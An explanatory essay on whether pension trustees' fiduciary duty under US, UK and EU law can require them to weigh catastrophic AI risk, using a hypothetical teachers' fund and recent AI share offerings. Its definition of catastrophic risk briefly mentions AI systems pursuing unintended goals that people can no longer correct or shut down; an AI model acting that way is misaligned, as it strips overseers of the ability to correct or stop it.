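# Can investors' fiduciary duty be made to cover catastrophic AI risk?

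## The proposal and the investors it concerns

Institutional investors pool other people's money and invest it on their behalf. The main kinds are pension funds, insurers, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. Many of them have a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to manage another's property loyally and carefully on that person's behalf. Over the past twenty years, many lawyers and regulators have come to read this duty as allowing investors to consider matters such as climate change, and some read it as requiring them to. A newer proposal extends that reading to artificial intelligence. It holds that if AI might cause a catastrophe that would hurt the people whose money is invested, then investors who finance AI companies may have a duty under existing law to take that danger into account.

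Angelo Calvello, a police pension trustee and columnist for Institutional Investor, has argued that asset owners who never ask about the safety of the most advanced AI may be in breach of their duty. Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) make a broader argument in *Financing Our Final Hour*, that institutional investors have good reason to manage catastrophic risks, including those from nuclear war, climate change and new technologies, through what they buy and how they use their shares. They searched some 15,000 papers on catastrophic risk for work dealing directly with corporate governance or business ethics and found only one relevant piece, which did not address global catastrophes directly.

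### From the saver to the company

A hypothetical pension fund for one American state's schoolteachers has $10 billion in assets. Its youngest members are in their twenties and will draw pensions into the 2090s; its oldest retired decades ago. Both are *beneficiaries*, the people the fund holds the money for. The fund is an *asset owner*, and a board of trustees runs it. The trustees leave share purchases to an *asset manager*, a firm such as BlackRock that invests for a fee. They tell it to put half the money into a fund that tracks the MSCI World index, a list of large and medium-sized companies from developed countries. The manager buys a small stake in every company on the list.

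Money moves down this chain from teacher to trustees to manager to company, and obligations run in the opposite direction. A company's directors owe their duties to the company and, ordinarily, to its shareholders as a body. The manager owes the pension fund care, honesty and obedience to its *mandate*, the contract that sets out what it may buy and how much risk it may take. (A manager with a mandate to track an index cannot drop a company merely because the manager dislikes it.) The trustees owe the teachers the full fiduciary duty even after they hire a manager, because they must still choose the manager sensibly and monitor the results. A teacher has no direct claim on the directors of an AI company that her savings helped to fund, so her interests can influence them only through the pension fund and the manager.

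If the fund's investments fall short of what it has promised, the state generally has to make up the difference, so taxpayers also bear some of the risk of a portfolio they did not choose.

### Loyalty, prudence and ESG

Fiduciary duty has two main parts. The *duty of loyalty* requires trustees to serve only the beneficiaries' interests. They may not hire a manager because he is a trustee's cousin, or buy a failing stadium's bonds to please the governor. The *duty of prudence* requires them to show the care and skill of a capable investor and to inquire as one would, including into dangers that are not obvious from a share price. A loyal trustee can still be imprudent, for example by putting the whole fund into one company because he sincerely believes it will do well.

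An *ESG factor* is an environmental, social or governance matter that may bear on an investment, such as a company's carbon emissions, its treatment of workers or the independence of its board. Investors may care about these factors for two different reasons, and much of the dispute over ESG comes from confusing them. Suppose two of the teachers' trustees want to sell the fund's stake in a coal company, one because she expects carbon rules to shrink its profits and the other because he thinks mining coal is wrong. The first trustee is making an argument about prudence. The factor she points to is *financially material* if its effect on risk or return is likely enough and large enough that a prudent investor would weigh it. The second trustee may be right about coal, but he has to explain why the teachers' retirement money should be invested according to his convictions, which is a question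 about loyalty.

Instead of selling their shares, the trustees could use the rights that come with them to influence the company. This is called *stewardship*, and it includes voting at the annual meeting, talking privately with the board, and putting a resolution to other shareholders. In practice, the asset manager often does this for the funds whose money it runs, so its views carry more weight than its own capital would give them.

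Kemp and colleagues list six motives investors might have for acting on global risks, which are moral obligation, legal obligation, the wish of an institution to last forever, profit, the avoidance of losses, and the interest that very large, diversified investors have in the health of the whole economy. They think the moral argument holds for every investor and every catastrophic risk, while the legal and financial ones vary with the country, the institution and the danger. Fiduciary duty is therefore a narrower basis for AI safety than the moral argument, but it has the advantage of being enforceable. They point out that ethical claims depend on individual consciences and public opinion, whereas a court can hold a trustee to a legal duty even if the trustee feels no moral concern.

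### What counts as a catastrophe

*Catastrophic AI risk* here means the chance that advanced AI, through misuse or loss of human control, causes mass death, lasting economic collapse or human extinction. Misuse would include a group using an AI model to help design a pandemic virus. Loss of control would mean that AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. This is a high threshold. Kemp and colleagues use a range that starts at the death of 10 to 25% of the world's population and ends at extinction.

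When financial writers discuss "AI risk", they mostly mean something other than catastrophe, such as a fall in AI share prices. The shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 47% in the autumn of 2026, and John (2026), in *'There is no escaping'*, treats the fall as a warning to public pension funds. The loss was painful but purely financial, and for centuries investors have seen popular stocks get expensive and then drop. A fund could avoid that risk by owning fewer AI shares and still be fully exposed to a catastrophe that an AI company caused.

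Catastrophic risks can be divided further into disasters that people survive and extinction. Suppose an engineered pandemic kills one person in ten and halves the value of the stock market. Most of the teachers are still alive and still need pensions. Their fund has shrunk from $10 billion to about $5 billion, but it still exists, and its trustees can describe the loss as they would one caused by a world war or a great depression. Now suppose that everyone dies. The financial loss is total, but there are no teachers left to be poorer for it, no fund to make up the shortfall, and no court in which to sue the trustees. A collapse that leaves people alive but their institutions in ruins falls between these two cases. Kemp and colleagues write that "there are no shareholders, churches or universities in a collapsed civilisation", and give this as a reason for long-lived institutions to act early.

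The distinction matters because an argument built on financial loss may apply very differently to the two cases, and because many of the people most worried about AI are worried specifically about extinction. Kemp and colleagues decline to set a minimum probability and require only that a risk be plausible and consistent with background scientific knowledge. That is not enough to make a risk financially material, since materiality depends on likelihood as well as size.

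### What investors already own

The question has become a practical one for the teachers' fund over the past ten years. According to Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, seven companies with a large stake in AI (Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceXAI) made up about a fifth of the MSCI World index in late October 2026. That share moves with prices, and Nvidia's slide will have shifted it. On that figure, though, the fund's $5 billion in index-tracking shares includes roughly $1 billion in the seven, even though no trustee voted to bet on AI. Among the seven, Alphabet is the parent of Google, a *frontier developer* (a company that builds the most capable AI models), while Nvidia and Broadcom supply chips to such companies.

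Real funds are in much the same position. John reports that American state and local pension funds hold at least $578 billion in AI-related stocks, with Nvidia the largest single holding. Anthony Randazzo, who directs the pension research group Equable, told Royal (2026), in *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?*, that some public funds lack good regular reporting on where their shares are. The total may therefore be hard to break down by fund. In Britain, Fitzpatrick (2026) writes in *Does Nvidia put your pension and investments at risk?* that millions of savers do not know how concentrated their pensions are in technology and AI. Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on "hidden" AI risks in pension portfolios* reports that the country's Pensions Regulator has issued guidance to help trustees find such hidden exposure. These sources concern the risk that AI shares lose value, but they also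 show that the beneficiaries of ordinary pension funds now own a substantial part of the industry.

Kemp and colleagues claim that investors help to fund these dangers, as well as owning shares in the companies responsible. The sociologist Ulrich Beck had described the great risks of modern society as unforeseen results of how whole systems behave. Kemp and colleagues reply that a small number of people often foresee, develop and fund these risks. As evidence, they note that a hundred companies account for 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988, that fewer than 30 private companies maintain and develop the world's nuclear weapons, and that in an older survey 39 of 72 projects to build machines with roughly average human abilities were inside companies. These figures are evidence that companies do much of the dangerous work, but weaker evidence that shareholders fund it. Someone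 who buys a share on the stock exchange pays its previous owner, not the company. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain why past campaigns to sell tobacco and arms shares did those industries so little financial harm.

A sale of new shares is different, and the largest in history took place in November 2026. Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, priced its first public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) put the proceeds at $81 billion. The total had risen to about $93.5 billion when the sale closed on 20 November, because the banks that ran it took up an option on another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). Of that total, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven technology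 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately at the same price. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years.

Index funds will buy shares soon afterwards, without judging whether Anthropic is a good or safe investment. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on that exchange, on 21 December, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) notes that funds tracking the index will have to buy the shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) cites an estimate from the bank Berenberg that purchases by funds tracking this and other indexes could exceed $19 billion in the first month.

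The company they are buying into is also legally unusual. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, will be able to elect or remove a majority of the board, so Anthropic could choose strategies that do not earn its investors the most money, as Ortutay points out.

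The sale went ahead amid open argument about the danger. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. On the day of the pricing, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published a statement against the company. It has since gathered more than 1,000 signatures, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Amodei and these critics disagree about whether Anthropic should be building such systems, but they agree that the systems could be dangerous, and anyone who bought the shares could have known this.

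### The argument in five premises

The case for using fiduciary duty against catastrophic AI risk has five premises.

1. Institutional investors owe loyalty and prudence to the people whose money they manage. The teachers' trustees may not run the fund for their own ends, or carelessly.
2. Prudence requires an investor to weigh every financially material factor, whatever its label. If an AI disaster would damage the fund as a war or a banking crisis would, the trustees cannot ignore it on the ground that it sounds like ESG, or like science fiction.
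3. Catastrophic AI risk is such a factor. It is likely enough, and its effect on the fund large enough, that a prudent investor would weigh it.
4. The investors who finance AI firms are under the duty and have power over the firms. Both halves are necessary: a billionaire who invests his own fortune has no beneficiaries to be loyal to, and a pension fund with a sliver of the votes may have no way to make a board listen.
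5. Weighing the risk would change what the firms do. The trustees would have to vote, bargain, sell or refuse to buy in some way that makes an AI company more careful than it would otherwise have been.

If all five premises are true, existing law gives AI companies' owners a reason to demand safety and the companies a reason to provide it. The conclusion depends on all five, and someone who thinks each has an independent 80% chance of being true should put the chance that they all hold at only about 33%.

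A premise can also be partly true. Prudence might cover a pandemic that halves the market but not extinction. And "weighing" a risk requires little. On one reading, trustees have weighed the risk of AI catastrophe if they read a report on it, discuss it for an hour and then keep every share.

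## When fiduciary law permits or requires attention to ESG factors

Premise 2 is that prudence *requires* an investor to weigh every financially material factor. Much of what people cite for it shows only that the law *allows* this, and some concerns a different idea, that investors should do good with other people's money.

Suppose a trustee of the teachers' fund proposes to ask Alphabet's board how it tests its AI models for dangerous abilities. She might think the law allows the trustees to ask, because a failure could cost the fund money. She might think the law requires them to ask, and that they would breach their duty if they never did. Or she might want safer AI for the sake of the world, whether or not it affects the teachers' pensions. The case for using fiduciary duty against AI risk depends on a legal requirement, because permission alone would let worried trustees act without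 making indifferent ones do so. A trustee who acts for the world's sake may be disloyal to the teachers.

*Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020), by the American law professors Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff, divides ESG investing into two kinds according to motive. Selling coal shares because you expect lower profits is *risk-return ESG*. Selling them because you think mining coal is wrong, or investing to help third parties, is *collateral benefits ESG*. American trust law requires a trustee to act solely in the beneficiaries' interest, so Schanzenbach and Sitkoff conclude that collateral benefits ESG ordinarily breaches the duty of loyalty. This is true even if the fund loses nothing, because the sole-interest rule prohibits mixed motives. Risk-return ESG is lawful if the trustee reasonably concludes that it will benefit the beneficiaries financially and has no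 other motive.

They also deny that the law makes ESG investing compulsory. Share prices may already reflect a known danger, and a trustee could sensibly buy shares in a company with a poor ESG record because other investors have undervalued it. This is a good argument against a duty to favour companies with high ESG scores, but a weaker one against a duty to consider ESG factors. A trustee who studies an AI company's security failures and then buys the shares because they are cheap is not following an ESG strategy, but she has weighed the factor, which is all premise 2 requires.

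### How the modern reading developed

*Cowan v Scargill* (1985) is an English case about a coal miners' pension scheme. Five of the scheme's ten trustees came from the National Coal Board and five from the miners' union, whose president was Arthur Scargill. The union's trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped adding to its overseas investments, gradually sold those it had, and kept out of energy industries that competed with coal. The judge, Robert Megarry, ruled against them. He held that when a trust exists to provide financial benefits, the beneficiaries' best interests are normally their best *financial* interests, and that trustees must put their own politics aside. He allowed for a rare exception. If all the beneficiaries were adults who strictly condemned alcohol or armaments, for example, they might not count extra income from those sources as a benefit.

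The union also argued that keeping money in Britain would strengthen the economy and with it the coal industry. Megarry answered that even so large a fund could make no material difference to the national economy, and that any benefit to members was too speculative and remote. An investor makes a similar argument if she presses one AI company to be careful in order to protect the whole economy and therefore her beneficiaries. She would need better evidence for each step than the union had.

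Many lawyers drew a broader rule from the case, that trustees should ignore everything but profit. The law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer disputed this in a 2005 report for the UN Environment Programme Finance Initiative (UNEP FI), a partnership between the UN agency and financial firms. Freshfields examined the law of nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. It reasoned that if ESG factors can affect financial performance, an investor who uses them to predict performance is doing ordinary investment analysis. It concluded that using them this way was "clearly permissible" and "arguably required" in all nine countries. It added that investors could also act on a consensus among beneficiaries, or use ESG factors to choose between investments of equal financial merit. This was a respected firm's opinion, but it was written for a client that wanted more ESG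 investing. Freshfields had little case law to cite and inferred the requirement from general duties, so the requirement was only arguable.

In *Fiduciary Duties of Investment Intermediaries* (2014), the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, found "no impediment" to trustees taking account of ESG factors that are or may be financially material (quoted in Karamally and Franco, *Redefining Fiduciary Duty*, 2025). It went further and said trustees *should* take account of financially material factors. It considered the ESG label unhelpful and instead distinguished financial factors, which affect the balance of risk and return, from non-financial ones, which an investor cares about for some other reason.

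The Commission set a two-part test for non-financial factors. Trustees may act on such a factor if they have good reason to think that the members share the concern, and if the decision carries no risk of significant financial detriment to the fund. Members need not be unanimous. For example, trustees might safely assume that most members object to cluster bombs, which an international treaty bans. Where members plainly disagree, the Commission advised trustees to keep to financial factors. Its reports do not bind courts, though judges take them seriously.

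A year later UNEP FI and the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed network of investors, published *Fiduciary Duty in the 21st Century* (2015) with other UN bodies. It dropped the "arguably" and declared that failing to consider long-term drivers of value, including ESG issues, "is a failure of fiduciary duty". Its evidence was a review of law and policy in eight countries and the views of investors, lawyers and officials. This shows where professional opinion was heading, which matters because courts judge prudence partly by what competent investors do, but no court had announced the rule. Karamally and Franco, who write for a climate advocacy group, cite a later PRI count of over 730 policy revisions across 48 of the 50 largest economies that support investors in considering sustainability. The count combines binding law with voluntary codes, and a policy can support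 investors in considering sustainability without requiring them to do so.

### The United States

In the United States, the law that applies depends on the type of fund. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs private employers' pension plans, including 401(k) plans, in which workers choose from a menu of funds. ERISA does not cover state employees' pension funds, so the teachers' trustees must follow their own state's law.

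Under ERISA, a fiduciary must act prudently and solely in the interest of the plan's members, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits. The Supreme Court held in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014) that "benefits" means financial benefits. That leaves very little room for pursuing an ESG goal for its own sake. Most of the debate since then has been about which factors count as financial.

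The Department of Labor, which enforces ERISA, has changed its position on ESG factors with each president. In November 2020, under Donald Trump, it told fiduciaries to focus on financial factors. Joe Biden's department thought this had produced a "chilling effect" on proper uses of ESG factors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on Selecting Private-Sector Pension Plan Investments* (2026), and it issued a replacement in November 2022. The draft stated that prudence "may often require" an evaluation of the economic effects of climate change, which came close to creating a duty. The final rule stated only that risk and return factors "may include" those effects, depending on the facts. So even Biden's rule permitted ERISA fiduciaries to consider climate change but did not explicitly require them to.

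Twenty-five states sued over the rule in January 2023 (Almazora, 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*). Two months later Congress voted to cancel it, by 50 to 46 in the Senate and 216 to 204 in the House, but Biden vetoed the measure. In July 2024 an appeals court ordered that the states' case be reconsidered, because the Supreme Court had just ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute (Almazora, 2026). After Trump returned to office, the department told the same court that it would write a new rule, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The law firm added that fiduciaries still had to be prudent while the guidance was changing.

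The department announced its new proposal on 23 November 2026 and gave the public 60 days to comment. The proposal would delete the explicit reference to ESG factors. It would also remove the "tiebreaker", which lets a fiduciary choose an ESG fund for its other benefits when the alternatives are financially indistinguishable, and a provision that lets employers consider workers' wishes when choosing which funds to offer. It would extend the standard of loyalty to voting and talks with companies, which the department says investors have used to press ESG goals. An official said an ESG fund would "very rarely" suit a retirement plan.

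Some accounts overstate how far the Labor Department's proposed rule goes. Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, describes it as prohibiting 401(k) plans from considering ESG factors. But *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers' Retirement Security* (2026), from the campaign group As You Sow, acknowledges the department's position that the rule is not a categorical ban, even though the group strongly opposes it. As You Sow objects to the fear the rule would create. The department estimates that more than $15 billion would leave ESG-related investments, roughly half of what ERISA plans hold in them.

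For a fiduciary worried about AI, the new rule would change less than those figures suggest. It would delete three words from the regulation, but the statute would still require prudence. If she thinks an AI company's weak security will lose savers money, she would still be allowed to act on that. She would no longer have explicit permission, though, and an investigator might ask whether her financial reasons were her real ones. The 2022 version remains in effect until the department finishes the new rule.

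A statute would be harder to reverse than a rule. The Protecting Prudent Investment of Retirement Savings Act, which House Republicans introduced in 2025, would amend ERISA to require fiduciaries to base decisions on "pecuniary", or financial, factors. It has not become law. In February 2026 the chair of the House committee responsible for ERISA wrote to California's public employees' fund, objecting to its climate investing and labour standards. Rissman, in *When Fiduciaries Collide*, sees the letter as a veiled threat to extend ERISA to state pension plans, which would also cover the teachers' fund.

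US states currently differ sharply on whether public funds may consider ESG factors. *The Legal Limits of ESG in Fiduciary Decision-Making*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the legal scholar Asif Salahuddin, surveys their rules. Illinois expressly recognises that sustainability factors may be financially material, and Maryland requires its public pension managers to assess climate risk. Florida, Arkansas, Kansas and others restrict public funds to pecuniary factors. Most of these restrictions depend on the reason for a decision, so they don't necessarily rule out considering AI safety. Florida's 2023 law counts a factor as pecuniary if the fund's managers prudently expect it to affect risk or return materially, and excludes the pursuit of social, political or ideological interests. A Florida trustee could therefore raise a frontier developer's security failures as a threat to returns. The judge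 in *Spence v. American Airlines*, a case opponents of ESG often cite, also treated considering a material risk for financial reasons as ordinary investing.

### A definition of "material" without systemic risk

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) drafts model bills for state lawmakers, most of them conservative, to adopt or adapt. These bills have no force until a state passes them. ALEC's model State Government Employee Retirement Protection Act confines fiduciaries to financial considerations, as the Florida law does, but also narrows the definition of "material". According to Rissman, the word would not cover any part of a risk or return that relates mainly to events that are "systemic, general, or not investment-specific in nature".

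ALEC's definition could exclude most of a fund's losses from an AI disaster. The teachers' fund has $5 billion in index-tracking shares, about $1 billion of it in seven AI companies. Suppose an AI system disables payment networks for weeks, and the resulting crisis takes 30% off every share on the index and a further 30% off the AI companies, because investors blame them. The fund loses $1.5 billion from the general fall and another $0.3 billion from the extra fall in the AI companies. Under ALEC's definition, the trustees could consider the $0.3 billion, because it is specific to particular investments. The other $1.5 billion, five-sixths of the loss, would not be material, although each dollar of it would hurt the teachers just as much.

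The worse an AI disaster is, the more of its damage falls on the economy as a whole, and trustees could not consider that part. For most of the harm that people fear from advanced AI, a duty to weigh would therefore become a prohibition, since a trustee who acted on that harm would be using a factor the law had declared immaterial. The definition would also rule out the argument that very large, diversified investors should protect the whole market.

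Trustees may have a way around the exclusion, which appears to apply only if the events are also highly uncertain and in the distant future, a condition Rissman's quotation omits. If so, a trustee who expects an AI disaster within ten years could argue that ten years is not distant for a fund with members in their twenties. She would have to persuade a court or a state official of this, even though such a disaster has no precedent.

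ALEC's supporters want the exclusion because someone who predicts economic collapse can justify almost any demand. In July 2025, financial officers from 21 states complained in a letter to large asset managers that investors present uncertain outcomes, such as climate change, as certain and catastrophic in order to force immediate changes on companies. But the definition would exclude well-evidenced systemic risks as well as speculative ones. Under it, a trustee who saw in 2006 that bad mortgages threatened the whole banking system could have considered only the risk specific to particular banks.

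### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The basis for a duty is firmer for British trustees. Regulations made in 2018 require them to set out a policy on financially material considerations, which include ESG factors such as climate change. Karamally and Franco slightly overstate the change when they describe it as turning the Law Commission's view into law, because trustees only have to state a policy on what they consider material. Trustees who conclude in good faith that AI is not material to their fund have complied. Schemes with more than £1 billion in assets must also report on climate risk in detail, but they have no comparable duty for AI.

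In 2026 the government tried and failed to clarify the position. JD Supra's *UK Pensions* (2026) reported in February that the pensions minister had announced a plan for statutory guidance to help trustees consider systemic risks and members' standards of living. The government then proposed an amendment to its Pension Schemes Bill. According to the consultancy LCP, the amendment would have required ministers to issue guidance within twelve months, which could have covered the meaning of "financially material considerations" and of members' "best interests". Trustees would have been required to have regard to that guidance.

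Baroness Hayman, a member of the House of Lords, had already argued in a speech that trustees were confused about long-term structural risks and therefore too cautious (Parallel Parliament, *All 4 Baroness Hayman contributions to the Pension Schemes Bill 2024-26*). The law-firm briefing *Pensions Essentials March 2026* (2026) reports seeing no evidence that trustees misunderstood their duties, and suggests that the guidance would serve only to push them into a wider range of assets. Many British trustees have a similar worry, that governments want to direct pension money to favoured projects. The Lords defeated the amendment, to the surprise of the law firm CMS, and the Pension Schemes Act 2026 became law without it. CMS reports that a working group appears set to draft guidance anyway. Linklaters' *Pension Schemes Act 2026* describes the lost provision as practical support for meeting *existing*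 duties, so its defeat left those duties unchanged.

Lawyers disagree about how far fiduciary duty extends to ESG factors. Pension Policy International's *How fiduciary duty is shaping pension fund attitudes towards climate risk* describes two legal opinions from 2025, neither of them a court judgment. One, from March, argued that trustees can treat members' future standard of living as a financial factor. The other, from June, argued that investment fiduciaries already *must* consider sustainability, given what economists now know about the costs of climate change and the loss of nature. The article describes the usual British wording of "should", "can" and "could" as a language of permission.

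The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring investors to consider ESG factors. Its 2016 directive on workplace pension funds (IORP II) requires funds' risk-management systems to cover ESG risks to the portfolio. It also requires member states to let funds consider the long-term effects of their investments on ESG factors, but does not require funds to do so. A 2019 regulation on financial disclosure requires investment firms to explain how they build sustainability risks into their decisions, or why they think such risks are irrelevant. It defines these risks as environmental, social or governance events that could materially reduce an investment's value. A disaster caused by a badly governed AI company could fit that definition, although neither law mentions AI.

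Salahuddin concludes that European fiduciaries now face more legal risk from considering ESG too little than too much, whereas in some American states the greater risk comes from considering it at all. The legislation supports his conclusion better than his cases do. He cites a judgment against the Dutch state over its emissions, another against Shell, and a German ruling on how TotalEnergies advertised heating oil. None of them concerned a pension trustee, and in 2024 a Dutch appeal court overturned the order for Shell to cut its emissions. IORP II also gives him only limited support, because its preamble allows a fund to disclose that its investment policy does not consider ESG factors. In December 2025 the EU also agreed to exempt many companies from its laws on sustainability reporting and due diligence, which will leave investors with less information.

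### Three AI concerns

Suppose authors sue an AI company for copying their books to train a model. An investor would estimate the likely damages and the chance that a court makes the company withdraw the model. Damages of $3 billion would be only 0.2% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, but losing its main product would be a significant loss. Trustees can weigh this ordinary business risk under every rule described so far, including ALEC's. A trustee might instead want to sell the shares because she considers copying books theft. In America that reason is collateral, but in Britain it might pass the Law Commission's test if the members agreed and the sale cost little.

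A security failure by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, is harder to classify. If the agent leaks a hospital chain's patient records, its developer faces lawsuits and lost customers, and the analysis is similar to the one for copyright. If the same flaw lets attackers shut down hundreds of other companies in the fund's portfolio, most of the loss falls outside the developer. British and European trustees can count that loss as a risk to the portfolio, and so, in principle, can an ERISA fiduciary with a purely financial motive, but ALEC's definition would cover only the loss to the developer.

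Human extinction doesn't fit comfortably into either of Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's categories. An analysis of risk and return compares what a fund would pay its members under different choices, but if everyone dies, every fund pays the same. The teachers' main reason for avoiding extinction is that they want to live and want their children to live. Because American law requires trustees to pursue financial benefits, that reason is hard for a trustee to use, even though all the members share it.

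The Law Commission's test gives British trustees more discretion. They could reasonably assume that members object to human extinction. But members may disagree about whether AI threatens it, and the Commission advised trustees to consider only financial factors when an issue is disputed. How much the action could cost members also matters. Voting for a resolution to ask a company to publish its safety tests carries almost no financial risk. Selling the shares of all seven AI companies would remove a fifth of an index-tracking portfolio, and could cost members a great deal if the shares rose. The test might therefore allow the vote but forbid the sale. It only permits trustees to act, so no member could use it to force unwilling trustees to do so.

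### The case against the modern reading

Pension fund members often cannot move their savings. They did not choose the trustees for their views on climate change or AI, and most will never read the fund's voting record. A strict financial purpose protects members because they can check whether a trustee has followed it. A trustee who must justify every decision by risk and return has less room to serve her union, her governor or her conscience. If she may also appeal to the long-term health of society, members can hardly ever show that she was wrong. Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026) quotes a critic, Lund, who expects modest exceptions to grow into something monstrous and wants the law to prohibit trustees from considering any factor but the provision of retirement benefits.

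Critics can add that "financially material" can be interpreted broadly. Advocates often point to returns to show that ESG factors matter. As You Sow cites a University of Waterloo study in which technology companies' retirement portfolios without fossil fuels returned 8.9% more over ten years. Karamally and Franco cite a review of more than 2,000 studies, about 90% of which found a "non-negative" relation between ESG performance and financial results. But "non-negative" includes no relation, and the fact that technology outperformed oil for one decade is little evidence that it will in the next. None of these studies concerns AI safety, and a legal duty based on such figures would depend on the oil price.

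Research commissioned by the World Bank reached more sceptical conclusions. Harald Walkate reviewed the literature and interviewed about 30 specialists to find out whether fiduciary duty stopped investors from tackling climate change and the loss of nature. The resulting paper, *In the Line of Duty?* (Walkate and Stewart, 2024), concluded that the duty was "neither a blocker nor an enabler". In their view, it already allows or even requires investors to act on a material risk if the risk is evident and they can do something about it. The main obstacles are that investors struggle to show how large a systemic risk is and have few effective ways to reduce it. Redefining the duty would not remove those obstacles, and might draw attention away from governments, which have some power to reduce systemic risks.

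This last argument does not refute premise 2; the difficulty it raises is for the premises about materiality and power. The argument from accountability is more damaging, because it applies to honest trustees as well as dishonest ones. It supports a strict rule about motive and a demand for evidence. But it does not support ignoring a danger that a trustee has good financial grounds to fear, because the members being protected from her politics would also bear the loss. Lund's wording seems to let trustees consider such a danger, because protecting a pension fund from a risk that could wipe out half of it is part of providing retirement benefits.

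### What premise 2 can claim

For EU workplace pension funds, premise 2 is close to existing law on ESG risks. An advocate would still have to show that catastrophic AI risk counts as a material ESG risk, and even then a fund could consider it briefly and do nothing more.

In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission and the 2018 regulations support the view that trustees *should* weigh financially material factors, which would include an AI risk that they judge to be material. Trustees largely make that judgment themselves, and Salahuddin notes that British fiduciaries who act in good faith face little liability whether or not they promote ESG.

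For private plans in the United States, the case for considering AI risk is safest without the ESG label. ERISA's duty of prudence covers anything that materially affects risk and return, and neither the 2022 rule nor its proposed replacement makes an exception for AI. But neither names an ESG factor that fiduciaries must consider, so an advocate would have to argue from the general duty alone. For the teachers' fund, the answer depends on the state. Illinois law would help the trustee who wants to question Alphabet's board, and Florida law would let her if her reasons were purely financial. In a state that adopted ALEC's definition, she could ask about lawsuits and lost customers, but not about a collapse of the whole economy.

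## How compliance is judged: process and outcome

Suppose a retired teacher sues the trustees of her pension fund for ignoring the dangers of AI. The judge will look mainly at how the trustees behaved: what they investigated, who advised them, what they wrote down, and whether they kept checking after they bought the shares. The shares' performance matters mostly later, when the judge decides what the trustees owe her.

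### Conduct at the time of the decision

The American standard is the *prudent investor rule*, which most states have adopted through a model statute, the Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994). A trustee must invest as a prudent investor would, with reasonable care, skill and caution, and must make a reasonable effort to verify the facts. Courts assess each holding as part of the whole portfolio, so a risky share can be a prudent purchase for a diversified fund. They judge the decision by the circumstances at the time, not by hindsight. ERISA applies a similar test to private employers' plans, and many state pension funds have statutes with much the same wording.

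If the teachers' trustees had bought extra Nvidia shares in early 2026 after careful study, the autumn's 47% fall would not by itself make them imprudent. They would have breached their duty if they had bought on a tip from a trustee's brother-in-law, even if the price had then doubled. Sincerity would not excuse them either. "A pure heart and an empty head are not enough", a federal appeals court wrote in *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983), an ERISA case.

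The duty continues after the purchase. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), workers at an electricity company complained that their 401(k) plan offered mutual funds at retail prices when the same funds were available for less. The lower courts held that claims over funds added in 1999 were too late, because the workers sued in 2007 and the time limit was six years. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a trustee has a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, separate from the duty to choose them well. The Court did not settle how often or how closely a trustee must look. For an AI company the interval would have to be short, because a two-year-old review of its safety controls would describe models the company has since replaced.

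### Financial loss and real-world effects

One meaning of "outcome" in this debate is financial loss, which matters to damages. ERISA makes fiduciaries personally liable for losses that result from their breach, so members get no compensation for a careless decision that loses them no money.

Even a careless decision followed by a large loss may not lead to damages. When the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds split from the food company Nabisco in 1999, a group of its employees decided to remove Nabisco shares from the 401(k) plan. They talked for an hour at most and did no research. The plan sold the shares at a low price, and a takeover bid soon pushed the price up sharply. In *Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* (2014), an appeals court agreed that the process was imprudent, but held that the company would not be liable if it proved that a prudent fiduciary would have made the same decision.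 The trial judge later found that it had, and the appeals court upheld that finding in 2017. Trustees who never asked an AI company about safety could likewise argue that a prudent trustee would have asked, heard the answers and bought the shares anyway.

The other kind of outcome is the effect an investor has on the world. Freshfields, the law firm behind the 2005 report on ESG, brought this into the legal argument with *A Legal Framework for Impact* (2021), commissioned by the PRI, UNEP FI and the Generation Foundation. The 2021 report went beyond using ESG factors to predict performance and examined whether investors in eleven jurisdictions may, or must, try to change how companies and governments behave. It distinguished investors who seek such changes to protect their returns from those who seek them as ends in themselves. For the first group, it concluded that the law would probably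 require investors to consider trying to change behaviour where this could be an effective way to meet their financial goals, and to act accordingly. By this reasoning, if unsafe AI models threaten a fund's returns, making the models safer is a way to protect the fund.

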